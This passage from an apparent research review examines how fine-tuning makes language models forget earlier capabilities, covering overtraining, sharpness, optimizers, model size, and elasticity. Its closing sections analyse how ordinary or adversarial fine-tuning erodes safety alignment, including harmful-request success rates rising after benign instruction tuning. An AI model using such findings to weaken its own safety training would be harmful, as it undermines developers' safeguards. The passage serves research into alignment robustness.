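Going from 32 to 64 billion tokens lowers the loss without noise by 0.05. The loss increase caused by weak noise grows by 0.03 over the same interval, so the extra pretraining still helps. The increase caused by the stronger noise grows by 0.12, so the extra pretraining hurts. In both noisy columns, the loss falls and then rises as pretraining continues, reaching its lowest point at 64 billion tokens with weak noise and 32 billion with the stronger noise. Springer and colleagues saw this pattern in their models. Larger pushes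 moved the turning point to fewer tokens, and with a small enough push it might not appear until very late in pretraining.

### Learning rate in place of noise

The new data determines the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, so fine-tuning could affect a model differently from noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and film review classification. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate could be treated like adding a fixed amount of noise.

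The results followed the same pattern. At any given learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, and at higher rates the harm from extra pretraining set in earlier. At high rates, more pretraining eventually worsened performance even on the new task.

A developer would normally lower the learning rate for a more sensitive model. Whether that solves the problem depends on how quickly the best rate for the new task falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls fast, performance on both the old and new tasks keeps improving. If it falls slowly, the new task may improve while old abilities decline, and if it doesn't fall at all, both can decline. When the researchers tuned the rate for the new task, predictions of web text still got worse with long pretraining on four of the six datasets they highlight, and performance on the new task got worse on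 two.

### A theory with one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also prove that overtraining occurs in a simple network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. The pretraining task has d independent features of strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d, and the network learns them one at a time, strongest first. Each unlearned feature i adds σᵢ² to the loss.

If every weight receives noise with variance γ², learning feature n changes the noisy network's loss by roughly

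(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ.

Learning a feature of strength σₙ removes an error of σₙ², but noise in that feature adds 2dγ²σₙ to the loss. Suppose the strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and 2dγ² is 0.8. Learning the first three features lowers the loss by 6.6, 2.4 and 0.2, while learning the fourth raises it by 0.15. If the noise variance doubles, learning the third feature also raises the loss. Long pretraining makes this network fragile because the features it learns last are so weak that noise in them adds more error than learning them removes.

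The fine-tuning task has the same features as the pretraining task but with different strengths, and fine-tuning can change only the features the network has already learned. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and 2.5 in the fine-tuning task. A network that never learned the feature has an error of 1 on the pretraining task. A network that learned it and was then fine-tuned to 2.5 has an error of (2.5 − 1)², or 2.25. Pretraining long enough to learn a feature therefore makes the fine-tuned network worse at the pretraining task whenever the feature's new strength is more than twice the old one.

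Regularization, here a penalty on moving away from the pretrained network, can prevent this. If the penalty has the same weight as the new task's loss, the feature stops halfway, at 1.75. Its error on the old task is then 0.75², or 0.56, which is less than 1, so learning the feature was still worthwhile. But an error of 0.56 also remains on the new task, where there would otherwise be none. Springer and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty always delays the turning point and always makes the model learn the new task less well.

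Replay may offer a better trade-off between keeping old capabilities and learning a new task, because it doesn't directly penalise moving away from the pretrained model. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, either mixing in pretraining text throughout or shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss. Both methods reduced the harm from overtraining while keeping strong performance on the new task.

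### Is it the tokens or the learning-rate schedule?

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints have a serious confound. They come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues removed this confound in their small models by giving each one its own complete run that ended with a learning rate of zero. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

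Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) took the same precaution in *EvoLM*, using models with 1 billion parameters. After pretraining, they trained each model further on mathematical text and then on worked problems. Doubling pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens raised mathematics accuracy, measured on the majority answer of 16 attempts, from 14.2% to 16.1%. On other kinds of reasoning, accuracy fell from 25.6% to 24.8%, and from 31.6% to 29.9% in models that also went through RL. These declines are small, but they show that overtraining is at least possible without the confound.

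However, Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the effect. They explain this by sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from a minimum. In a valley with curvature c, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the valley. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out curvatures above 20, while 0.01 allows anything up to 200. Lowering the rate lets the model settle into a narrower valley, where later changes to the weights do more harm.

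Rofin and colleagues checked this in public models, including SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove causation.

The controlled runs do not rule out their explanation either. Even when every model ends at the same learning rate, a schedule over 128 billion tokens has 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as one over 4 billion.

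Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by pretraining models with and without the decline in learning rate. The table shows how far the constant-rate model's average score was above or below the best score with a falling rate.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (points) | After fine-tuning (points) |
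|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens plus midtraining | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant learning rate produced a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one every time. The gains are modest, and the scores combine what the models learned in fine-tuning with what they kept from pretraining. Yano and colleagues also found that a falling learning rate made the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp.

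Rofin and colleagues measure sharpness by adding noise to the weights and taking the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the noise. Higher sharpness therefore means that the same size of change in the weights moves the predictions further in nats. Longer pretraining can thus reduce the tolerance measured in weights without changing the tolerance measured in nats. These experiments do not test whether the tolerance in nats also changes.

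### Pretraining for flatter minima

If sharpness causes forgetting, a developer should be able to reduce forgetting by pretraining a flatter model. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. Near the end of pretraining, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so for a small move

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · (distance moved)² · κ,

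where distance is measured in the weights and κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. This curve has no flat stretch followed by a cliff, so it gives no support to claim 2. It does show how tolerance would depend on sharpness. If κ doubles, the model can move only 71% as far for the same rise in loss, and if κ triples, only 58% as far.

The main method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which changes each training step:

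1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a short, fixed distance uphill.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
3. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient.

The model learns weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Each step requires two gradients, which roughly doubles the compute it takes.

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, in models of 20 to 150 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared runs that had learned the new data equally well. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, an 80% reduction in forgetting. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

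The SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM's advantage does not come simply from learning more slowly, which would make its models behave like ones that stopped pretraining early. Models that predict text equally well can therefore tolerate different amounts of change. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while the SAM models showed no such increase in fragility in the range tested.

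Methods that use less compute also helped. Raising the peak learning rate reduced forgetting even where it made the base model worse. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning. Using SAM only while the rate was falling kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the compute.

The researchers then midtrained an OLMo 2 model on 50 billion tokens, once with SAM and once with the usual recipe. The model had 1 billion parameters and had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. The SAM version scored slightly lower on general benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less than the other version on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. It also lost 40% less when they rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory, which changes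 the model without training it on new data. But SAM did not reduce forgetting on a dataset about music.

Sharpness, the curvature at the starting point, seems to be only a rough guide to the damage done by a large push. Springer and colleagues found that large pushes did substantially more damage than the curvature formula predicts. Watts and colleagues, who used different models and fine-tuning data, found that the formula usually overestimated the damage and became less accurate with longer pretraining.

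### An optimizer whose advantage reverses

Changing the optimizer can also produce a better base model that is more fragile. Muon, which some leading developers have adopted, splits each update to a weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same size. This usually lowers the pretraining loss faster than AdamW does.

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and AdamW, then fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs. Muon gave the lower pretraining loss at every amount of data. Its models also learned new tasks better for a given amount of forgetting when there was little pretraining data, but the AdamW models did better when there was more. This remained true when the researchers chose the pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning instead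 of the lowest pretraining loss.

The reversal for fine-tuning on mathematics came at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. The total token counts were much closer, at about 10 billion and 6 billion respectively.

Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the models' logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the gap between the correct token's logit and the average wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong ones. If the correct logit is 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. If the correct logit rises to 14 and the standard deviation to 4, the gap widens but the ratio falls to 3. A disturbance proportional to the spread is then more likely to lift a wrong token above the right one.

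Muon models had the higher ratio when pretrained on little data, and AdamW models had the higher ratio when pretrained on a lot, which matches the reversal. The researchers also prove a version of this for a single matrix that stores facts. But the proof covers one training step and uses plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, so it is at best a partial explanation.

Other pretraining choices have similar effects. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In a 1-billion-parameter model with 140 tokens per parameter, the usual strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best scores on new tasks after fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 135-million-parameter model kept more of what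 it learned in post-training through later fine-tuning if its developers had mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining.

These results make the strong form of claim 4 hard to defend. A model's size, token count and pretraining loss are not enough to predict how much change it will tolerate, because models that match on all three can still differ in their learning-rate schedule, optimizer and data. Adding noise to the weights and measuring the damage would capture some of these differences and take little compute. But it would miss how a particular dataset interacts with the model. On the music data, for example, a flatter model forgot no less.

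## Whether larger models tolerate more change

Experiments have variously found that larger models forget less than smaller ones, more, or about the same amount when trained on something new. One reason to expect less forgetting is that a larger model has more weights in which to store new information. Much of the disagreement probably comes from other things that change along with size, such as the learning rate, the amount of new data per weight and how much the model still has to learn.

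### What the experiments found

According to Harmon and colleagues, Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forgot less, but those networks had at most about 100 million parameters. In 2023, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks and found that the larger models forgot more.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) cites a result from Luo and colleagues in which a model's score on the social science part of MMLU fell from 36.2% to 26.1%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost nearly all its accuracy above chance. A weaker model that started at 28% could have lost only about 3 points and would have looked more stable. This floor may explain part of the trend Luo and colleagues saw.

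Newer studies still disagree. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more when fine-tuned with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models forgot less about language pairs left out of the training data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found a steep fall in forgetting from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. (This is not the Han who studied weight decay.)

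| Study | Models | Parameters | Training | Measure of loss | Forgetting as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (2023) | BLOOMZ | 1 to 7 billion | Series of instruction tasks | Benchmark accuracy | More |
| Harmon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 3 to 32 billion | Instruction tuning | Questions right before and wrong after | Less |
| Harmon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 to 32 billion | More pretraining, on code | Same | No steady trend |
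| Thede and colleagues | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | 4 to 80 billion | SFT and DPO, legal and medical | Relative change in 52 metrics | No consistent trend |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 3 to 14 billion | SFT on science questions | Old tasks, at a given score on the new one | About the same |
| *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* | Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 7 billion | SFT on translation | Other language pairs | Less |
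| Bethune and colleagues | GPT-2 style | 0.04 to 1.27 billion | Further training on 12 kinds of text | Loss on pretraining text | Less |
| Han and colleagues | Pythia | 0.16 to 12 billion | Further training on Korean | Loss on old text | Less |

RLHF studies disagree in the same way. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the capabilities of small models but not large ones, while InstructGPT's largest model had some of the biggest drops in capability.

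The direction of the trend can also depend on the denominator. Harmon and colleagues count forgotten answers as a share of all questions, but a large model knows more answers and so has more to forget. They also report the maximum each model could have forgotten, which is its accuracy before training, minus lucky guesses. The table gives forgetting as a percentage of all questions and, in brackets, as a percentage of that maximum.

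| Training of Qwen2.5 | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | 6.8 (13) | 7.6 (13) | 8.0 (11) | 6.4 (9) |
| Instruction tuning | 8.5 (17) | 8.2 (14) | 8.0 (11) | 6.7 (9) |
| Instruction tuning of the Coder models | 13.0 (27) | 10.9 (19) | 8.9 (13) | 8.4 (12) |
| Reasoning, little data (s1.1) | – | 7.7 (12) | 5.3 (7) | 3.9 (5) |
| Instruction tuning, knowledge group only | 6.8 (14) | 15.0 (26) | 23.4 (30) | 15.3 (22) |

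In the first row, forgetting has no steady trend as a share of all questions, but as a share of what the models knew, it falls from 13% to 9% as the models get larger. In the last row, by contrast, on the questions that Harmon and colleagues label knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter model forgot more than twice as large a share as the smallest model.

These results do not establish that larger models tolerate more change, because the larger models may have changed less. In the s1.1 runs, both gains and losses shrank with size, with gains falling from 9.1% of questions at 7 billion parameters to 6.2% at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues suggest that a larger student is already closer to its teacher and has less to learn from it. They did not measure KL, so they can't tell whether the larger models tolerated change better or just changed less.

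Shenfeld and colleagues make a fairer comparison by comparing models at the same score on the new task. Larger Qwen models started with better general abilities, but they lost as much of their old abilities as smaller models did for a given gain on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* likewise found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still forgot catastrophically with bad training settings and forgot little or nothing with good ones. Limited capacity therefore can't fully explain forgetting.

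Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for every model and found no overall trend with size, but there were exceptions. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and losses in mathematics and completeness of answers occurred mostly in small and medium models. Multilingual losses had no consistent relationship with size. Larger size may therefore protect some abilities but not others.

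### A scaling law for LoRA

Kalajdzievski explained Luo's result by proposing that larger models forget more because they learn the new data better. The evidence came from a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned using LoRA with between 20 million and 640 million trained parameters. (The paper's appendix lists 640 million for the smallest setting, but that figure belongs to the largest.) The new data were either instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or 100 recent news articles.

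To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski ran both models on Wikipedia text and calculated the tuned model's cross-entropy against the original model's predictions. This number is above zero even before training, because the original model is never completely certain of its own predictions. For the instruction data, it followed a straight line:

forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 · (loss on the new data)

Each 0.01 drop in the new loss came with a rise of about 0.017 in forgetting. A straight line fitted to these results accounted for 94.5% of the variation, and a similar line for the news articles accounted for 97.4%.

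A second formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters P and the number of training steps N. For the instruction data it is

forgetting = 0.986 − 0.00347 · [(388,000/P)^0.0351 + (23.6/N)^0.147]^7.69.

Forgetting follows a power law shifted by a constant. With 20 million trained parameters, forgetting is 0.82 after 130 steps and 0.87 after 260. With 640 million, it is 0.92 after 260 steps. Training 32 times as many parameters adds about as much forgetting as doubling the number of steps.

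But P is the size of the adapter, not the model, so the formula cannot predict how a 70-billion-parameter model would behave. Extending the result from adapters to whole models also conflicts with later evidence. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models reached a lower loss on the new text and still forgot less of the old.

Kalajdzievski concluded that early stopping and smaller adapters cannot prevent forgetting without also reducing new learning. This may hold for the training recipe in these experiments, but later studies found that replay or a lower learning rate can greatly reduce forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. The straight line also failed for some other fine-tuning methods, such as training only the top three layers. Across these methods, it accounted for 18.5% of the variation, while the formula with P and N accounted for 87%.

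### Tokens that the new data never use

Han and colleagues looked for the weights where forgetting happens. They trained Pythia models and three other small models on 40 million tokens of new text, without replay. They tried a range of texts but mainly used Korean. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on old text, mostly English and computer code.

A model stores a vector called an output embedding for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token as the next one, it takes the dot product of that vector with its internal vector h for the text so far. The gradient of the loss on token t's output embedding is

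(p_t − 1) · h if t is the correct next token, and p_t · h if it is not,

where p_t is the probability the model gave to t. Each training step therefore raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. Tokens that never appear in the new data are only ever pushed down. This affects much of the vocabulary, since 85,143 of the 151,936 tokens in one Qwen model's vocabulary never appeared as a target in the Korean data.

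These pushes are tiny because the model already gives such tokens a low probability in Korean text. Adam makes them much larger. It moves each weight by about

η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant, normally 0.00000001. If the gradient always points the same way, m and √v are about equal and the weight moves by nearly η, however small the gradient is.

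Suppose the gradient on a weight is always 0.00000005. With the usual ε, the weight moves by 83% of a full step each time. If ε is 0.0001, it moves by only 0.05%. Han and colleagues used this larger value only for the output embeddings and changed nothing else in training. Tokens that appear in the new data have larger gradients, so the larger ε slows their updates much less.

Across seven models, the larger ε cut forgetting by 39 to 68% without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the output embeddings of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times had a similar effect, which supports the explanation. In a separate test, Han and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on mathematics with a little replay, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with the usual ε, but only to 65.4% with a larger one.

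The method has limits. In Pythia 410M, two of six runs with different random seeds recovered little and learned less Korean. When the new data were English instructions, which use much the same vocabulary as the old text, the larger ε removed only 6 to 15% of the forgetting. Even in the Korean experiments, at least a third of the forgetting remained, so much of the damage must arise elsewhere in the network.

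Han and colleagues also tried to repair the output embeddings after training, but this recovered less than 5% of the loss, and preventing the drift worked much better. They found that the embeddings had also changed in ways that compensated for the drift, so undoing one part of the change disturbed the other.

### Is forgetting in large models only deferred?

Each row of the next table shows a Pythia model after training on the same 40 million Korean tokens. Forgetting is in nats per token.

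| Model | New tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Forgetting, usual ε | Forgetting, larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 1.45 | 0.39 |
| 410M | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 1.4B | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 6.9B | 0.0058 | 0.00003 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 12B | 0.0034 | 0.00003 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Han and colleagues report that the smallest model lost 3.1 nats and the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.10, but the 3.1 comes from a run at ten times the learning rate in the table, at which the smallest model collapsed. When both models were trained at the same learning rate, the smallest lost 1.45 nats, still 14 times as much as the largest.

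The largest Pythia model tolerated training better than the smallest at a low learning rate but worse at high ones. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the largest model lost 6.0 nats and the smallest 3.1, and at 0.001 they lost 6.6 and 5.2. A study that used a single learning rate could therefore have found either trend.

The number of fine-tuning tokens per parameter also falls as the models grow, by a factor of about 70 across the table. Han and colleagues argue that the largest models forget little "because they are underfed, not because they are large". If so, more fine-tuning should make them forget more.

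To test this, Han and colleagues trained the two largest models on 160 million Korean tokens. The 6.9-billion-parameter model lost 0.31 nats, nearly three times the 0.11 it lost in the shorter run at the same learning rate. The 12-billion-parameter model, trained at a lower learning rate than in the table, had lost 0.04 nats after 40 million tokens and 0.08 after 160 million. They therefore describe forgetting in larger models as delayed rather than absent.

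The longer runs support only part of that conclusion. Forgetting rose between 40 and 80 million tokens but then nearly levelled off in both models. This may be because the learning rate was scheduled to fall during these runs, or there may be a limit to how much these models forget. To match the smallest model's 0.25 new tokens per parameter, the largest model would need about 3 billion tokens, almost 20 times as many as in the longest run.

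One pair of runs can be compared at nearly equal numbers of new tokens per parameter. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had lost 0.31 nats at 0.023 new tokens per parameter (160 million tokens in total), and the 1.4-billion-parameter model had lost 0.47 nats at 0.028. This gap is much smaller than the one at equal token counts, but the smaller model trained at about three times the learning rate, so even this gap may not be due to size.

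### Separating size from exposure

Pythia's developers pretrained every size on about 300 billion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the smallest model in the table and 25 for the largest. This is another confound, because long pretraining can make a model more fragile. The small models may have forgotten more partly because they were trained on more tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues report that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune, but this finding also combines the effects of size and training length. The same confound affects the comparison of 1- and 7-billion-parameter models in the overtraining experiments.

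A cleaner experiment would need at least three pretrained models, for example:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 160 billion | 160 |
| B | 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 |
| C | 8 billion | 1,280 billion | 160 |

Models A and B differ in both size and pretraining tokens per parameter, as do the models compared in the Pythia studies. A and C differ in size but have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and comparing B with C shows the effect of longer pretraining at a fixed size. All three would need the same data, optimiser and type of learning-rate schedule. Researchers would then fine-tune each model twice, once on a fixed number of new tokens and once on a fixed number per parameter. They would try several learning rates and compare runs that had learned the new task equally well. To test tolerance, they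 would also measure each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its starting model, on both old and new prompts.

Bethune and colleagues have done part of this. They pretrained all their models on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so comparing their models is like comparing A with C. Their formula can also be adjusted for the amount of new data. Without replay, its middle term is proportional to D^β / N^α, so if the new tokens D and the parameters N both grow tenfold, the term is multiplied by 10^(β − α). For arXiv papers, β = 0.30 and α = 0.74, so the term shrinks to 0.36 times its original value.

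For all 12 kinds of text, α is larger than β, and the factor ranges from about 0.36 to 0.68. By this formula, larger models forget less even when the new data grow in proportion to their size. This is the best evidence that size itself helps, and it counts against the view that large models forget less only because they get less new data relative to their size.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the learning rate changed here too. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at a thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, which was lower for the two largest models, so they fine-tuned those two at less than a third of the rate they used for the others. The three smaller models shared one rate, and a formula fitted only to them predicted the results for the larger two well, so the lower rate is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

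An equal rise in loss can also undo more computation in a large model. Bethune and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning can cancel up to 80% of a small model's pretraining progress. Larger models lose a smaller share, but each bit of their progress took far more computation to achieve, so forgetting wastes more GPU time in them.

The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the largest current ones. The largest model in the first table is an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion, and the leading American developers do not generally publish the sizes of their best models. Bethune and colleagues tested their formula on a model about four times as large as any they had fitted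 it to. Applying it to Llama 3.1 405B would mean extrapolating to a model more than 300 times as large as their largest.

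## Resistance to change and the ability to keep learning

Elasticity is a model's tendency to return towards its earlier behaviour, and plasticity is its ability to keep learning. Both are easy to confuse with tolerance, but of the three, only tolerance measures how much capability a model loses when it moves away from its prior.

Suppose two chat models both score 70% on MMLU, and a law firm trains each of them on its own documents:

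| Model | Examples that would undo its safety training | MMLU after the legal training | Examples needed to learn the legal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 45% | 1,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 69% | 20,000 |

Model A is elastic and learns quickly, but the legal training damages it a lot, so its tolerance is low. Model B is almost undamaged but learns slowly.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that elasticity comes from the relative sizes of the datasets a model has trained on. They treat the model as a compression program. A text to which a model gives probability P can be stored in about −log₂ P bits, so a lower training loss means better compression. The theory has four steps:

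1. Write every text as a string of 0s and 1s, and arrange each dataset as a tree whose branches carry the probabilities of the texts that begin that way.
2. Prune the tree below a certain depth, because a finite model can't learn patterns of any length. The theory assumes that larger models reach a greater depth.
3. Combine the trees of all the datasets, weighting each by its size.
4. Calculate how many bits the best code for the combined tree needs for each dataset.

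Ji and colleagues consider three datasets: a very large one for pretraining (D₁), a much smaller one for alignment (D₂) and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). They also assume that the probabilities in every pruned tree follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. They derive that, as D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data changes faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|. For Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data, that ratio is about 130.

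They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size takes the place of stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and each dataset takes the place of stretching:

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ∝ |D₂| · ΔKL₂.

### What the analogy does not establish

The theorem describes one model trained on all three datasets at once, whereas developers align a model after pretraining it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pretraining texts are refusals, as are all 10 alignment texts. A model that fits the mixture refuses 20 times in 1,010, or 2% of the time. A model trained on the alignment texts last would refuse much more often. The theory therefore starts from a barely aligned model and is a poor description of how alignment is lost.

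Even the direction of the change is doubtful. If D₃ adds four texts and two are refusals, the mixture's refusal rate rises from 1.98% to 2.17%, so the model compresses the alignment data slightly better. The paper's definition subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so the increase that Ji and colleagues derive should also mean better compression, but they read it as worse.

A model's weights stay where they are when training stops, but a stretched spring pulls back by itself, so the spring analogy also suggests a return that is not in the formula. If both springs stretch, the model is moving away from both datasets, but faster from the smaller one. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the theory's main weakness.

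### Resistance and rebound

The experiments can be judged separately from the theorem. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They had each checkpoint answer new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. The training loss was lower for the later checkpoints in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.167 when the last checkpoint was trained on the first one's answers and 0.235 when the first was trained on the last one's. The gap was smallest where the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

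This is weak evidence that going back is easier, because the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been easier to predict. A model's loss on another model's answers is the KL divergence between the two models plus the entropy of the answers.

To test rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but with a little negative training their scores fell faster and dropped below those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed.

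The models with the most positive training ended up lowest, and this is the result that needs explaining. Taken literally, the spring analogy predicts the opposite, because a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should give way less under the same pull. The initial fall need not involve any pull from pretraining, since the negative examples also push the model directly towards the behaviour being measured.

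Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with pretraining across TinyLlama checkpoints from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues interpret both trends as increasing elasticity, but larger models may just learn more from each example. Larger models also changed faster when the researchers reversed the order and did the negative training before the positive, which is consistent with either explanation. All of these tests scored sentiment or safety, so they don't show whether the models lost any capability during training.

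### Does harmless training pull a model back?

Training on neutral data is a better test of elasticity, because the data isn't chosen to push the model towards the old behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on selections of 3,000 ordinary instructions from a set of 15,000. One selection contained the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, and another contained examples with gradients near the median. The table gives the KL divergence from each trained model to the pretrained and aligned models, and how often harmful requests succeeded.

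| Model and examples | KL, pretrained | KL, aligned | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

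Before this training, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. Large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and less safe. That fits elasticity, but the comparison doesn't include the aligned model's distance from the pretrained one, so it doesn't show how far any selection of examples moved a model back.

Another, simpler possible explanation is answer length. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, where a chat model would normally write more. Learning to answer briefly could bring a model's outputs closer to a base model's without any force from pretraining. Bach and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. They found a slight match in the last layer and none in the middle layers, a result they call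 preliminary.

Within each model, safety fell as KL divergence from the aligned version increased, as claim 1 predicts. However, the loss at a given distance differed between the models. Llama was much less safe at 0.14 nats than Qwen was at 0.17.

### Curvature instead of dataset size

In a model with a billion weights, a random update would put only about a ten-millionth of its squared length into any given 100 directions. If safety depends on so few directions, ordinary fine-tuning should almost never disturb it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a reason why it does, which makes no use of dataset sizes. (This is not the Springer who studied overtraining.) Their account has three conditions:

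- Safety is very sensitive to movement in a few directions and hardly affected by the rest.
- The first fine-tuning step barely moves the model in those directions.
- The new task's gradient changes as the weights move, and it turns towards the sensitive directions.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and s, that both start at zero. The safety loss is 50s², and the new task's loss is −u − 0.1us. The slope of the task loss with respect to s is −0.1u, which is zero at the start, so the first training step changes only u. Once u has grown, training also moves s. After training for a time t, u is about t and s is about 0.05t², so the safety loss is about 50 · (0.05t²)², or 0.125t⁴. This is about 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2.

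Springer and colleagues prove that, under their three conditions, the safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Safety could therefore seem stable for a while and then fail abruptly without the model crossing any boundary. Such a failure would not be evidence for the threshold in claim 2 because, as in the theory of steering, the loss of a perfectly trained model increases linearly with forward KL, here measured on safety prompts.

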